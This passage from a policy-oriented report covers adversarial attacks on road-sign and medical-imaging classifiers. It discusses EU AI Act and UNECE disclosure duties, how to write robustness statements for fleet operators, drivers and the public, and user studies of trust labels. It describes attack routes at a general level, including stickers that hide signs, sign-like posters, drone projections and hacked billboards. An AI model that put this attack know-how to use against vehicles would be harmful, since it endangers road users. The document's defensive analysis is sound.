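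This argument is strongest against imperceptible perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. The break-even calculation for choosing between two models supports their doubt when attacks are rare. For a car with a human driver, a fallen sign may be more dangerous than one with stickers, because the driver can still read the sign with stickers.

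Vehicles also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of attacks through printed advertisements, reproduces examples of a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. These examples don't give an error rate. The 15 correct readings of unaltered signs in Wang and colleagues' tests are compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%, and those signs were clean, upright and in full sun. To compare the risk from attackers with the risk from dirt, snow and wear, a fleet operator would need its own vehicles' error rate under those conditions.

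Security researchers can better explain why someone would use an appearing attack than a hiding attack, because knocking down a sign can't make a car stop on an open road. An attacker could put up a convincing copy of a real sign, but people would see it too, and a poster that resembles an advertisement might stay up longer. Nassi and colleagues add that someone who projects an image from a drone, or hacks a digital billboard's computer, doesn't have to approach the scene and leaves no physical evidence there. A hacked billboard could also affect many cars, one after another.

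These replies justify testing for false signs, but not for tiny perturbations on real ones. They also don't undermine Gilmer and colleagues' main point about design. A car that copes safely with a missing stop sign, or with a sudden and implausible speed limit, has some protection whether the cause is an attacker, a storm or an ordinary detection error.

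## Deciding who is told, and what the rules require

A carmaker that learns its cameras miss stop signs with certain stickers could tell its regulator, the companies that run its cars, the drivers or the public. These groups can do different things with the news, and the law entitles some of them to much more information than others.

### What each audience can act on

| Audience | What they can do with the information | What they can't do |
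|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as a fleet operator or hospital | Choose another system, restrict its use, monitor its errors | Repair the model |
| Driver | Watch the road, override the car, not buy it | Tell which signs the detector will misread |
| Clinician | Examine the scan without the system's help | See an imperceptible perturbation |
| Pedestrian or patient | Very little | Choose or override the system |

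A deployer has the most options, and each of its decisions affects many users. A fleet operator that learns its cars can adopt a misread speed limit can tell drivers to set the speed by hand, or compare the signs the cars report with a map of real ones. It can also buy a different model next time. To compare products, it needs results from the same attack, budget and kind of image for each.

A driver needs a short, specific warning. Someone who knows that the car may stop for a stop sign in an advertisement can be ready to override it, but a driver can't act on a robust accuracy of 73.71%. If the car only displays signs, the advice is to read the signs on the road, whether or not there is an attacker. Buyers can avoid the car only if the information names the model and is available before the sale.

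A pedestrian can't choose or override the approaching car, and usually can't tell what software it runs. Residents can report a defaced sign, but their safety depends mostly on the manufacturer, the deployer and the regulator. That is a good reason to give the regulator the full results even when the public gets only a summary.

### Instructions for deployers in the EU

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 13*, a high-risk AI system must come with instructions for use. The provider, which is the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name, has to write them so that deployers can understand them. Several of the required items concern robustness:

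- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, including the accuracy metrics
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels
- any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- the measures for human oversight
- the maintenance the system needs, including software updates

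On a natural reading, the second item would require a provider to describe any effective attack on its system that it knows about. The article doesn't specify how much detail is enough. A provider could probably explain that printed patterns can hide an object without supplying the patterns.

The duty is to inform deployers, and most drivers aren't deployers. The Act's definition (reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an archive copy of the original law) excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, which would include a parent driving a child to school. A hospital is a deployer, and the clinicians it employs normally get the information through it.

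The law gives the hospital some reason to pass the information on. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must also support the AI literacy of staff who operate such systems, though a 2026 amendment clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any individual reaches a particular level.

### How the Act treats adversarial examples

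The robustness and cybersecurity levels in the instructions refer to Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that this article divides what machine learning researchers call robustness into two legal categories. "Robustness" covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise without an attack. "Cybersecurity" covers deliberate attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address.

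A hospital engineer who looks up "robustness" in the instructions may therefore find how well the system works on the slightly different images from a new X-ray machine. Results from attack tests such as PGD or AutoAttack belong under "cybersecurity". The split is not entirely consistent, since one of the Act's introductory recitals describes resistance to attacks as part of "technical robustness".

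The Act also sets different standards for the two, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because a provider has less control over what outsiders do. They conclude that the Act does not require complex models to resist every attack. The measures must suit the risks and the state of the art, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

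This is realistic, but it leaves the provider a lot of discretion. The Act sets no norm, perturbation budget or minimum score. A network like the one Mądry and colleagues trained can look far stronger under a transfer attack than under a direct one. Without a common test, a provider could truthfully report either result, and a buyer who saw only the transfer result would badly overestimate the network's resistance.

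Technical standards are meant to fill this gap. Nolte and colleagues point out that the choice of accuracy metric alone can make a model look more robust, and they ask for standards to guide that choice. They also note that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. They read the Act as requiring the provider to assess each component and then combine the results. For a scanner, the components would include the software that prepares the picture and the classifier that labels it.

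### When the duties begin

Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

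The EU postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Some deployers may wait longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it may generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys an imaging system in 2029 could therefore receive an exempt one because the first unit went on sale in 2027.

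The European Commission may also limit particular duties, including those in Articles 13 and 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Hospitals therefore can't yet be sure whether the AI Act or medical device law will govern the information they receive.

### Why cars fall largely outside Articles 13 and 15

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Section B includes the EU's type-approval laws for motor vehicles, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For high-risk systems in Section B products, the amended Act applies only a short list of articles, which excludes Articles 13 and 15.

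The AI Act applies to cars indirectly. It amends the type-approval laws so that the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. Until such rules exist, a carmaker doesn't have to give a fleet operator Article 13 instructions for its sign recognition, even though the operator is a deployer.

A carmaker might also argue that a speed limit display is only a convenience and so isn't high-risk. In 2026 the European Union amended the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for non-safety purposes such as user assistance, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger people. Article 13 doesn't apply to the sign reader in either case, because it covers only high-risk systems and a high-risk sign reader would fall under the Section B exemption.

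### What drivers must be told

Vehicle law sets the rules for drivers. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that continuously help with both steering and speed while the driver supervises. It doesn't cover a car that only displays road signs.

The manufacturer must give drivers free, easily accessible information in language a non-technical audience can understand. The information must explain the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities and limitations, the conditions it is designed for, what its messages mean and how to override it. The manufacturer must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

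None of the required topics specifically concerns altered signs. A sentence in the manual saying that the camera may misread signs would arguably be enough to meet the rules, but it would omit the cases a driver might most want to know about, such as a stop sign in an advertisement.

The approval authority gets more information than the driver. If a manufacturer declares a limit on the system's operation that the system can't detect, the manufacturer must document the limit and justify why the system can operate safely without detecting it. An altered sign could be such a case, because the detector gives no indication of the error. But the requirement applies only if the manufacturer declares the limit, and it doesn't give the driver access to the explanation.

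The regulation also affects what happens after a sign is misread. The system must aim to determine the speed limit and display it continuously. When the limit changes, the system must alert the driver with a sound or vibration, but the driver may switch this alert off permanently. If the new limit is lower than the system's current maximum speed, the system must adopt it automatically, though the manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject changes first.

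A system that follows this regulation could therefore lower the car's maximum speed to 5 km/h in response to a false sign like the posters described earlier, unless the driver had a chance to reject the new limit. The change must remain controllable for the driver, but the regulation doesn't require the system to check that the new limit is plausible.

The rules give more protection against a false high limit. They bar the system from assisting above the highest speed limit in the country, so where that limit is 70 mph, it couldn't accelerate the car to the 85 mph misread from McAfee's altered sign. It might still accelerate to 70 on a road with a limit of 35.

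UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the information, and warns that better systems may lead drivers to supervise less. The rules are still changing. The United Nations (2025) notified governments of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to revise the passages on system limits and driver disengagement.

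EU law has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. This function determines the speed limit from road signs, map data or both and alerts drivers who exceed it. Drivers can override it or switch it off, which limits the harm from a false sign if they notice the error.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of obtaining approval before sale, and no federal safety standard specifically covers traffic sign recognition. Manufacturers must notify owners of safety defects, but it is unclear whether a weakness that appears only when someone alters a sign would count as one. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates offences for marketing that could make people think a car can drive itself when it can't. Those offences don't require a manufacturer to describe how its sign recognition fails.

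### How medical imaging compares

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, recommending that labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. It also listed model evasion, which includes adversarial examples, among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is not binding, but it gives manufacturers a clearer idea of what the regulator expects than a general duty to describe limitations does.

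A hospital can also do more than a driver can after learning that a classifier is vulnerable. Anyone can reach a road sign, but an attacker usually needs access to the scanner, the hospital's network or the stored files to change the pixels of a scan. The hospital can restrict who may alter images and check that the file reaching the classifier matches the one the scanner produced. This check can stop a perturbation added in between, even if the classifier itself is not robust.

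Detailed labelling is therefore easier to justify for a scanner than for a car. A hospital has technical staff who can use the label, and an attacker who reads it still has to get into the hospital's network. Patients, like pedestrians, rarely choose the software and depend on others to act for them.

### The cars that researchers did not name

Wang and colleagues found that one of the four production cars they tested missed stop signs bearing either of two sticker patterns. They told the manufacturers of all four cars but, under their agreement with the companies, did not publish which result belonged to which car. They listed five models, four of which they had tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

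An owner of one of these cars can't confirm from the paper that it is the vulnerable one. If all five models are equally likely, the chance is 20%. Some owners can rule their car out, because the vulnerable car displayed both stop signs and speed limits, while the other three displayed only one kind. An owner whose car displays both still can't be sure, because the untested model may also display both.

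The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a fleet operator. Suppose an operator runs 20 cars of each of the five models and wants drivers to stop relying on the stop-sign display in the vulnerable model. Unless it knows which model that is, it has to restrict all 100 cars. Knowing the name would let it restrict only 20 and ask the right manufacturer when a repair will be ready.

Wang and colleagues say the anonymity is meant to protect the affected companies. It may also protect drivers, but how much depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who puts stickers on a public stop sign can't choose which cars pass, so knowing which cars are vulnerable is of limited use for causing harm at random. It is more useful for attacking a particular person whose car the attacker knows. Even then, secrecy would make the attack more expensive but not prevent it, because the attacker could borrow or rent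 likely models and test them, as the researchers did.

The benefit to the owner is also limited, because a driver who watches the road can see a stop sign with stickers on it and doesn't need the dashboard display. Knowing which product is affected matters more to someone choosing a car, to a fleet operator, and to anyone whose car brakes or changes speed in response to signs. Publishing the name would also put pressure on the manufacturer to fix the problem. McAfee named the Tesla models and the Mobileye camera in its 2020 tests, so owners could at least check whether the result applied to their hardware.

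### Public, delayed and restricted disclosure

When researchers disclose a weakness publicly right away, owners and buyers learn about it while they can still act, and other researchers can check the claim. But attackers also learn about it before the manufacturer has repaired it. The argument for waiting is strongest when a repair is close and attackers are unlikely to find the weakness on their own.

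Delayed disclosure is common in software security. The researcher tells the manufacturer first, gives it a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. Without the deadline, the manufacturer would have less reason to hurry.

Private disclosure with a repair deadline works less well for adversarial examples than for ordinary software faults. A programmer can often remove a fault completely, but retraining a road-sign detector against one sticker pattern may leave it vulnerable to others and reduce its accuracy on clean signs. Older cars may never receive the new model. If the deadline passes without a repair, the researcher can still publish a warning and advise owners not to rely on sign detection.

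Restricted disclosure gives the details only to parties such as the manufacturer, the regulator and selected deployers. It suits material that an attacker could use directly, but it slows research. Without the original code, Wang and colleagues couldn't establish exactly why one of their rebuilt attacks worked much better than the published version.

These approaches don't have to cover all the information in the same way. A sensible division would depend on who can use each part:

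| Information | Main use to the public or deployers | Use to an attacker | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of error and how to respond | Immediate precautions | Small | The public, at once |
| The affected model and software version | Buying, restricting use, demanding a repair | Moderate | The regulator and fleet operators at once, the public after a fixed period |
| Success rates and test conditions | Comparing products, planning restrictions | Moderate | The regulator and deployers at once, the public with the model's name |
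| A pattern ready to print | None | Large | The manufacturer, the regulator and researchers who need it for testing |

Wang and colleagues did not follow this division. They said they would publish their code and data, but withheld the names. Publishing the code helps other researchers test cars and defences, and the earlier papers had already described much of the method. But attackers can also use the code, and owners, who have little use for it, could have used the names.

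The agreement may have made the manufacturers more willing to respond, which is a benefit if it leads to a repair. But the researchers didn't need it to get access to the cars, because they had borrowed or rented them. A time limit on the anonymity would have kept most of the benefit to the manufacturers and eventually given owners an answer.

A fleet operator can make disclosure a condition of purchase without waiting for new research or legislation. The contract can require the manufacturer to report any known attack on the exact model and software version it supplies. A private buyer rarely has that bargaining power and depends on what the manufacturer discloses voluntarily or because the law requires it.

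## Writing a robustness statement for each audience

A fleet operator that gets such a clause into its contract still has to specify what the manufacturer's report must contain. Otherwise, the manufacturer could satisfy the clause by writing "our system is robust against adversarial attacks," which gives the operator no useful information.

### What to include, in order

A usable statement has seven parts. The result comes fourth because a reader can't interpret it without the first three.

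1. What the testers altered, and by how much. For digital pictures, this means the norm and the budget. For road signs, it means the material, the share of the sign it covered and the number of different patterns.
2. The attacker they assumed. A fleet manager will understand "someone who owns the same car and can try out patterns on it" more easily than "black-box".
3. The test and the software version, including who ran the test, under what conditions, and what counted as a correct answer.
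4. The result, as counts.
5. The result for a comparable model without the defence.
6. What the testers did not test.
7. What the reader should do.

The version matters because retraining can change a model's behaviour considerably. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives results for the first and fifth versions of a filter for toxic comments. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated such terms much more evenly. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a supplier issue a new document whenever it changes the service. The supplier could add test results to a document but never remove them, which would stop it from quietly dropping a bad result.

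Counts show how much evidence is behind a percentage. A score of 70% could mean 7 correct answers out of 10 or 700 out of 1,000. With 10 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, while 1,000 answers narrow the range to between 67% and 73%.

### What the existing forms include

| Form | Intended reader | Information on robustness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers, buyers, regulators, people affected | Whatever the developer adds under general headings | No heading for attacks |
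| Supplier factsheet | Developers who use an AI service | Attacks considered, methods and results | The supplier can answer without numbers |
| Care label | People who don't want to study the model | Grades from A to D on three tests | No test on physical objects |
| Energy-style label | Managers and customers choosing a model | A robustness score, which also counts towards an overall grade | The overall grade can hide a weak score |
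| Owner's manual | Drivers | A list of conditions that cause errors | No counts |
| Live signal | Drivers, while driving | A blank or special display when the software is unsure | No signal when it is confidently wrong |

A model card is a one- or two-page description of a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest nine sections, none devoted to adversarial robustness. A developer could report attack results under "quantitative analyses" and mention untested stickers under "caveats and recommendations", but nothing in the format prompts this. The sample card for a smile detector gives error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals, but doesn't mention attacks. Mitchell and colleagues describe "adversarial testing" as a separate tool that can complement the card.

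Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card too. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better. A pedestrian would have little use for even a well-written card on a sign detector.

Arnold and colleagues' factsheet is a better starting point for a fleet operator. It includes questions on whether the supplier checked the service against adversarial attacks, which attacks it considered, how it tested them and what it found. However, a supplier can answer these with very little detail, as in their sample factsheet for a fictitious fingerprint reader. The sample gives the device's ordinary error rate as 3.7% and its average matching time as 0.44 seconds. On attacks, it names two kinds, cites the test method and concludes, "Our service passed these tests." A buyer can't tell how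 many attempts the supplier made or what counted as a pass. Arnold and colleagues say they expect a real supplier to give much more detail, and they want standard metrics so that suppliers can't choose flattering ones.

Care labels replace such descriptions with grades. In *The Care Label Concept*, Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021) graded four ImageNet classifiers on three robustness tests, along with accuracy, speed, memory and energy use. The adversarial test, which uses PGD, is confusingly named "Noise". "Corruptions" covers artificial image damage and "Perturbations" covers gradual changes, neither optimised against the model.

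For the noise grade, Morik and colleagues started with a budget of 0.001 and kept halving it until the attack had almost no effect on accuracy. The best model tolerated a budget of about 0.0000156, and MobileNetV3, in second place, tolerated about 0.0000005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, MobileNetV3's budget is about 1/8,000 of a single brightness step, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about 32,000 times as large.

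The grades are also relative, so the second-best of four models gets a B however weak it is. MobileNetV3 tolerated about twice the budget of the third model and four times that of the last, a difference of only one or two halvings of the budget. Morik and colleagues conclude that such networks shouldn't be used in safety-critical areas, but a buyer who sees only MobileNetV3's A and B grades for robustness could easily conclude the opposite.

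Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, studied a later label that looks like the European Union's energy label. It combines scores for accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use into one grade, and users can change the weight of each score. Adjustable weights help users who know their priorities, but the same model can get different grades depending on the weights. Several people in the study misunderstood the robustness score, and some suggested adding a second page to explain the measurements. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, an account of the same study, concludes that a single label isn't enough for all audiences.

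Owner's manuals describe errors in everyday language. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists 29 conditions in which the system may misread, miss or be slow to identify a sign, including "The sign is rotated or damaged." It also warns that the car may display signs that don't exist, for example because a signboard looks like a real sign. Toyota's list in *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* includes stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead and dirty or faded signs, and Toyota adds that an error in these conditions "does not indicate a malfunction". Neither list mentions deliberate alteration or gives error rates. A driver may not need to know whether a sign was damaged or deliberately altered, since the right response is the same, but a fleet operator needs error rates to estimate its risk.

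A live signal can show the driver when the system is uncertain. According to Tesla's *Speed Assist*, the screen may show no speed limit when the system is unsure of it, and speed warnings then don't take effect. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication* describes a special screen for when the camera can't correctly classify a supplementary sign, such as a time restriction. Mazda's screen is more informative, because a missing speed limit on Tesla's could also mean that there is no sign.

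Neither signal is reliable during an attack. If stickers keep a detector from finding a stop sign at all, it gives no confidence score for that sign. If they make a classifier choose the wrong sign, its confidence may be high, as it was in many of the digital attacks described earlier.

### An invented example for three audiences

Every figure in this example is invented. A manufacturer tests a sign reader that displays signs to the driver but doesn't control the car. It shows the correct sign on 990 of 1,000 approaches to clean signs, 940 of 1,000 approaches to dirty or partly covered signs, and 700 of 1,000 approaches to deliberately altered signs. A fleet operator would receive this statement:

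| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Alteration | 20 sticker patterns on stop and speed limit signs, each covering up to 10% of the sign; 50 approaches per pattern |
| Assumed attacker | Owns the same car and can try out patterns on it, but can't see the model's parameters |
| Test and version | Software 4.2; an independent laboratory; a closed road in dry daylight at 25–35 mph. A stop sign counts as correct if the display shows it at least 40 metres ahead, and a speed limit if the display shows it by the time the car passes |
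| Result | Clean signs: 990 of 1,000 correct. Dirty or partly covered signs: 940 of 1,000. Altered signs: 700 of 1,000. Of the 20 patterns, 14 never caused an error and 6 always did: 5 hid the sign and 1 made a limit of 30 appear as 50 |
| Same software without the defence | Clean: 992 of 1,000. Dirty or partly covered: 942 of 1,000. Altered, with patterns chosen separately for this version: 400 of 1,000 |
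| Not tested | Night, rain, higher speeds, projected light, and posters or screens that imitate signs |
| What to do | Tell drivers to follow the signs on the road. Don't use recorded speed limits to discipline drivers. Ask for a new statement after every software update |

The number of patterns matters as much as the number of approaches. If each pattern either always works or never does, the attack test is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, and a result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 85%. An attacker who finds one of the six successful patterns will keep using it, so the average of 700 is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform against that attacker.

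Posters that imitate signs need a separate test, because driving toward real signs doesn't measure how often the car displays a sign where there is none. The testers would have to drive past such posters and count the false signs the car displays.

The operator can use the counts to estimate how many errors to expect in its own traffic. Suppose its cars pass 10,000 signs a day, of which 9,000 are clean, 990 are dirty or partly covered and 10 carry stickers like those in the test. With the defence, it should expect about 90 errors a day on clean signs, 59 on dirty or partly covered ones and 3 on those with stickers. Without the defence, it should expect about 72, 57 and 6. The defence prevents three errors a day caused by attacks but adds about 20 ordinary ones, so its value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The operator needs the results for the undefended version to make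 this comparison.

The driver needs only two sentences:

> The display can miss a sign or show the wrong one, especially if the sign is dirty, partly covered or has stickers on it. Always read the signs on the road, and follow them if the display is blank or shows something different.

These sentences leave out the counts because a driver should do the same thing whether the sign reader is right 700 or 900 times out of 1,000. The figure of 990 might also encourage drivers to rely on the display. The sentences also cover a blank display, which a driver would see if stickers had hidden the sign.

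The public summary is for people who are choosing a car or who share the road with one:

> An independent laboratory tested this car's sign reader on a closed road in dry daylight. The reader showed the correct sign on 990 of 1,000 approaches to clean signs, 940 of 1,000 approaches to dirty or partly covered signs, and 700 of 1,000 approaches to signs with stickers designed to mislead it. Without its defence against such stickers, it was correct on 400 of 1,000 approaches to signs with them. The laboratory did not test it at night, in rain or with fake signs on posters and screens. The results do not show how often people alter signs on public roads. Drivers must always read the road signs themselves. If you see an altered sign, please report it to the road authority.

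The summary doesn't say which patterns worked, and the operator's version gives only their number and effects, without the designs.

### Four ways to mislead the reader

Combining the results into one grade hides important differences. The invented sign reader averages about 88% correct over the three conditions. Another product that was correct on 877 of 1,000 approaches in every condition would have the same average and could get the same grade, but it would make 123 errors per 1,000 clean signs instead of 10. If the grade also counted energy use, an efficient chip could offset missed stop signs.

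People may read a headline such as "70% robust" as a 70% chance of being safe. The figure applies only when a car approaches a sign that someone has altered in the tested way. In the fleet's traffic, the sign reader would misread an altered sign about 3 times in every 10,000 signs, a much lower risk than 30%. But when a car approaches a sign with one of the six successful patterns, the chance of a correct display is close to zero. Neither number is the chance of a crash, because the driver may see the sign and stop.

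"Certified robust" can mislead people even when the mathematics is correct. An accurate statement of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet result at a radius of 1.0 would be: "For about 185 of 500 test pictures, the correct answer is certified against any change smaller than 1.0 in the ℓ₂ norm. Stickers can cause much larger changes, which this certificate does not cover." A certificate against patches can cover some stickers, but the statement must then include the largest patch size and the fact that the test used digital pictures.

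Honda's list of 29 conditions is thorough, but the list itself doesn't tell drivers what to do, and no driver can check every condition while approaching a junction. Volvo's *Road sign information* handles a narrower problem better. It explains that an old speed restriction may stay on the display if the car misses the sign that ends it, and tells the driver to follow the applicable rules of the road in the meantime. Tesla likewise tells drivers not to rely on Speed Assist and to choose a safe speed for the traffic and road conditions.

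### Whether drivers should receive figures at all

One argument for giving drivers no robustness figures is that the manufacturer should carry the risk. Drivers don't receive a failure rate for their brakes. Arnold and colleagues explain that people trust brakes because of testing, standards and safety measures, and because failures are extremely rare. In *Yes we care!*, Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about patients, who assume that someone has properly approved their medicines and diagnostic methods. On this view, a manufacturer whose sign reader fails on 300 of 1,000 altered signs should improve it, restrict what it does or pay for the harm it causes, rather than ask drivers to study the number.

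Publishing a robustness figure could also help the manufacturer avoid blame without making the car any safer. After a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the driver had read about the weakness and chose to rely on the display anyway. Toyota already tells owners in its manual that "Driving safely is solely the responsibility of the driver."

This is a good reason to keep figures off the dashboard and out of short instructions to drivers. It applies even more strongly to passengers in a driverless car, who can't correct a misread sign. It is a weaker reason for withholding the figures from buyers, because the comparison with brakes assumes that sign readers meet a demanding standard, and the vehicle rules described earlier don't set a minimum score for altered signs. Arnold and colleagues note that the United States requires an approved laboratory to test children's products, and a sign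 reader subject to a comparable requirement could reasonably come with less information. Until such a requirement exists, hiding the figures would prevent buyers from comparing cars and reduce the pressure on manufacturers to improve.

A manufacturer can also publish a figure without shifting the risk to the driver. Legislators can make manufacturers liable for defects, disclosed or not. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a factsheet could be the basis of a service agreement. A fleet operator could use such an agreement to hold the manufacturer to its own figures. In the invented example, the contract could require every later version to show the correct sign on at least 700 of 1,000 approaches in the same test, and require the manufacturer to pay for repairs or replacement cars if a version falls short.

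## Testing whether people understand and use the statement

Drivers and fleet managers may not understand a robustness statement or act on it, even if its figures are accurate and the contract is strict. To find out, researchers have to give the statement to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups do.

### Why decisions matter more than trust

Many studies of AI labels ask people how much they trust a system. A higher rating is desirable only if the system deserves it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) explains that people may watch a system less carefully if they overestimate it and ignore its correct outputs if they underestimate it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, identifies appropriate reliance and better task performance as the aims of trust calibration.

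Appropriate reliance means following a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a driver passes 100 signs, and the dashboard display is correct for 80 of them and wrong for 20. Without a label, the driver follows 70 of the correct displays and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, which makes 82 good decisions. With a reassuring label, the driver follows 76 of the correct displays but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, which makes 80. The driver probably trusts the display more with the label, but also follows 16 wrong displays instead of 8.

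Knowing the overall error rate doesn't solve this problem. A driver who knows the display is right 80% of the time, and therefore follows it on a random 80% of signs, makes a good decision only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for a driver who always follows it. To do better than 80%, the driver has to know when the display is likely to be wrong, for example when a sign has stickers on it.

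Trust ratings can also fail to reveal errors. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading explanations, found that people who based their trust on an AI system's explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as correct ones.

### Labels and seals

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people without technical expertise, then surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

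In the high-stakes cases, average trust rose by 9.12 points from 49.37, and willingness to use the AI rose by 8.41 points. In the low-stakes cases, trust rose by 6.57 points from 66.72, and willingness rose by 4.60 points. About 81% of respondents said they would prefer an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns.

These results show that a label can make people more favourable towards an AI system, but they don't show that it helps people use one. Nobody in the study used an AI system or saw one make a mistake. The survey also had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, and some respondents may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected.

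The label was an existing Swiss one for digital services, based on 35 criteria. Its "reliability" section includes keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. Some interviewees noticed that the label gave no accuracy figures and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". A driver who saw "reliability" on the label of a sign-reading system could easily think it meant that the system reads signs correctly.

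Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues reached a different result in *In seal we trust?* (2024), an online study whose plan they had registered in advance. Trust seals generally did not affect participants' trust in the AI system, but trust did increase among those who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

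The before-and-after ratings in the Swiss survey may explain part of the disagreement, because they drew every respondent's attention to the label. The issuer may matter too, so an experiment should check whether readers recognise and trust the laboratory named in a robustness statement. Such trust would be another reason to measure decisions, because a respected name could also lead people to follow wrong outputs.

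*Certified But Imperfect*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, examined how people respond when certified AI systems make mistakes. The figures here come from a summary of the paper, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, by the consulting company OwnYourAI. In the experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, those who saw a certificate rated their trust at 3.53, compared with 3.19 for those who did not, and reported being slightly less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87).

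After people had used the system, their trust depended mainly on its reliability, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. But when a certified system performed badly, it disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, which lowered their trust indirectly. According to OwnYourAI, the certificate also helped people who used an unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often. Appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, which matters most during an attack, but the summary gives no corresponding figure for this.

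### What people assume when a label is missing

A manufacturer with a poor test result may prefer to publish nothing. Whether this works depends on what buyers assume about a product without a label.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label that rated their trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high. Higher levels increased people's trust, intention to use the product and the value they placed on it. People rated products without a label about the same as those with an intermediate one, so a manufacturer whose product would earn the lowest level could gain by leaving the label off.

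de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments on certification labels. The first had 128 participants, most of them living in Germany. Across the experiments, labels increased trust and the intention to use AI, and labels that listed the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect than simple ones. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less.

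Together, these results suggest that leaving out the label helps a weak product until buyers see labelled competitors. They also support making robustness statements compulsory, because a buyer can't tell whether a manufacturer without one failed the test or never took it. However, both studies measured opinions and intentions, and neither asked people to make decisions with a working system.

### What practitioners make of a robustness score

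The practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed about energy-style labels are closer to the people who might choose a system for a company. There were 16 of them, and 11 described themselves as AI engineers or experts. During the interviews, they compared two labels for ImageNet classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | "Corrupted Robustness" | Energy per picture | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
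| MobileNetV3Small | 63.2% | 59.3% | 0.61 watt-seconds | A |
| EfficientNetB4 | 81.3% | 68.4% | 1.64 watt-seconds | C |

The classifier with lower accuracy and robustness has the better grade because the grade also rewards speed and low energy use. Judging by its name, the robustness score seems to come from a test on damaged pictures, but a buyer might think it measures protection against attackers.

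Interviewees thought labels would help experts communicate with less technical colleagues, but they disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify their own models. The labels also seemed to make people pay more attention to energy use. The interviews help identify which parts of a label confuse people, but they can't show whether the label leads to better purchases. A direct test would be to ask buyers which of the two classifiers they would choose for a safety task and count how many pick the one with grade A.

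### Accuracy figures and the choice of system

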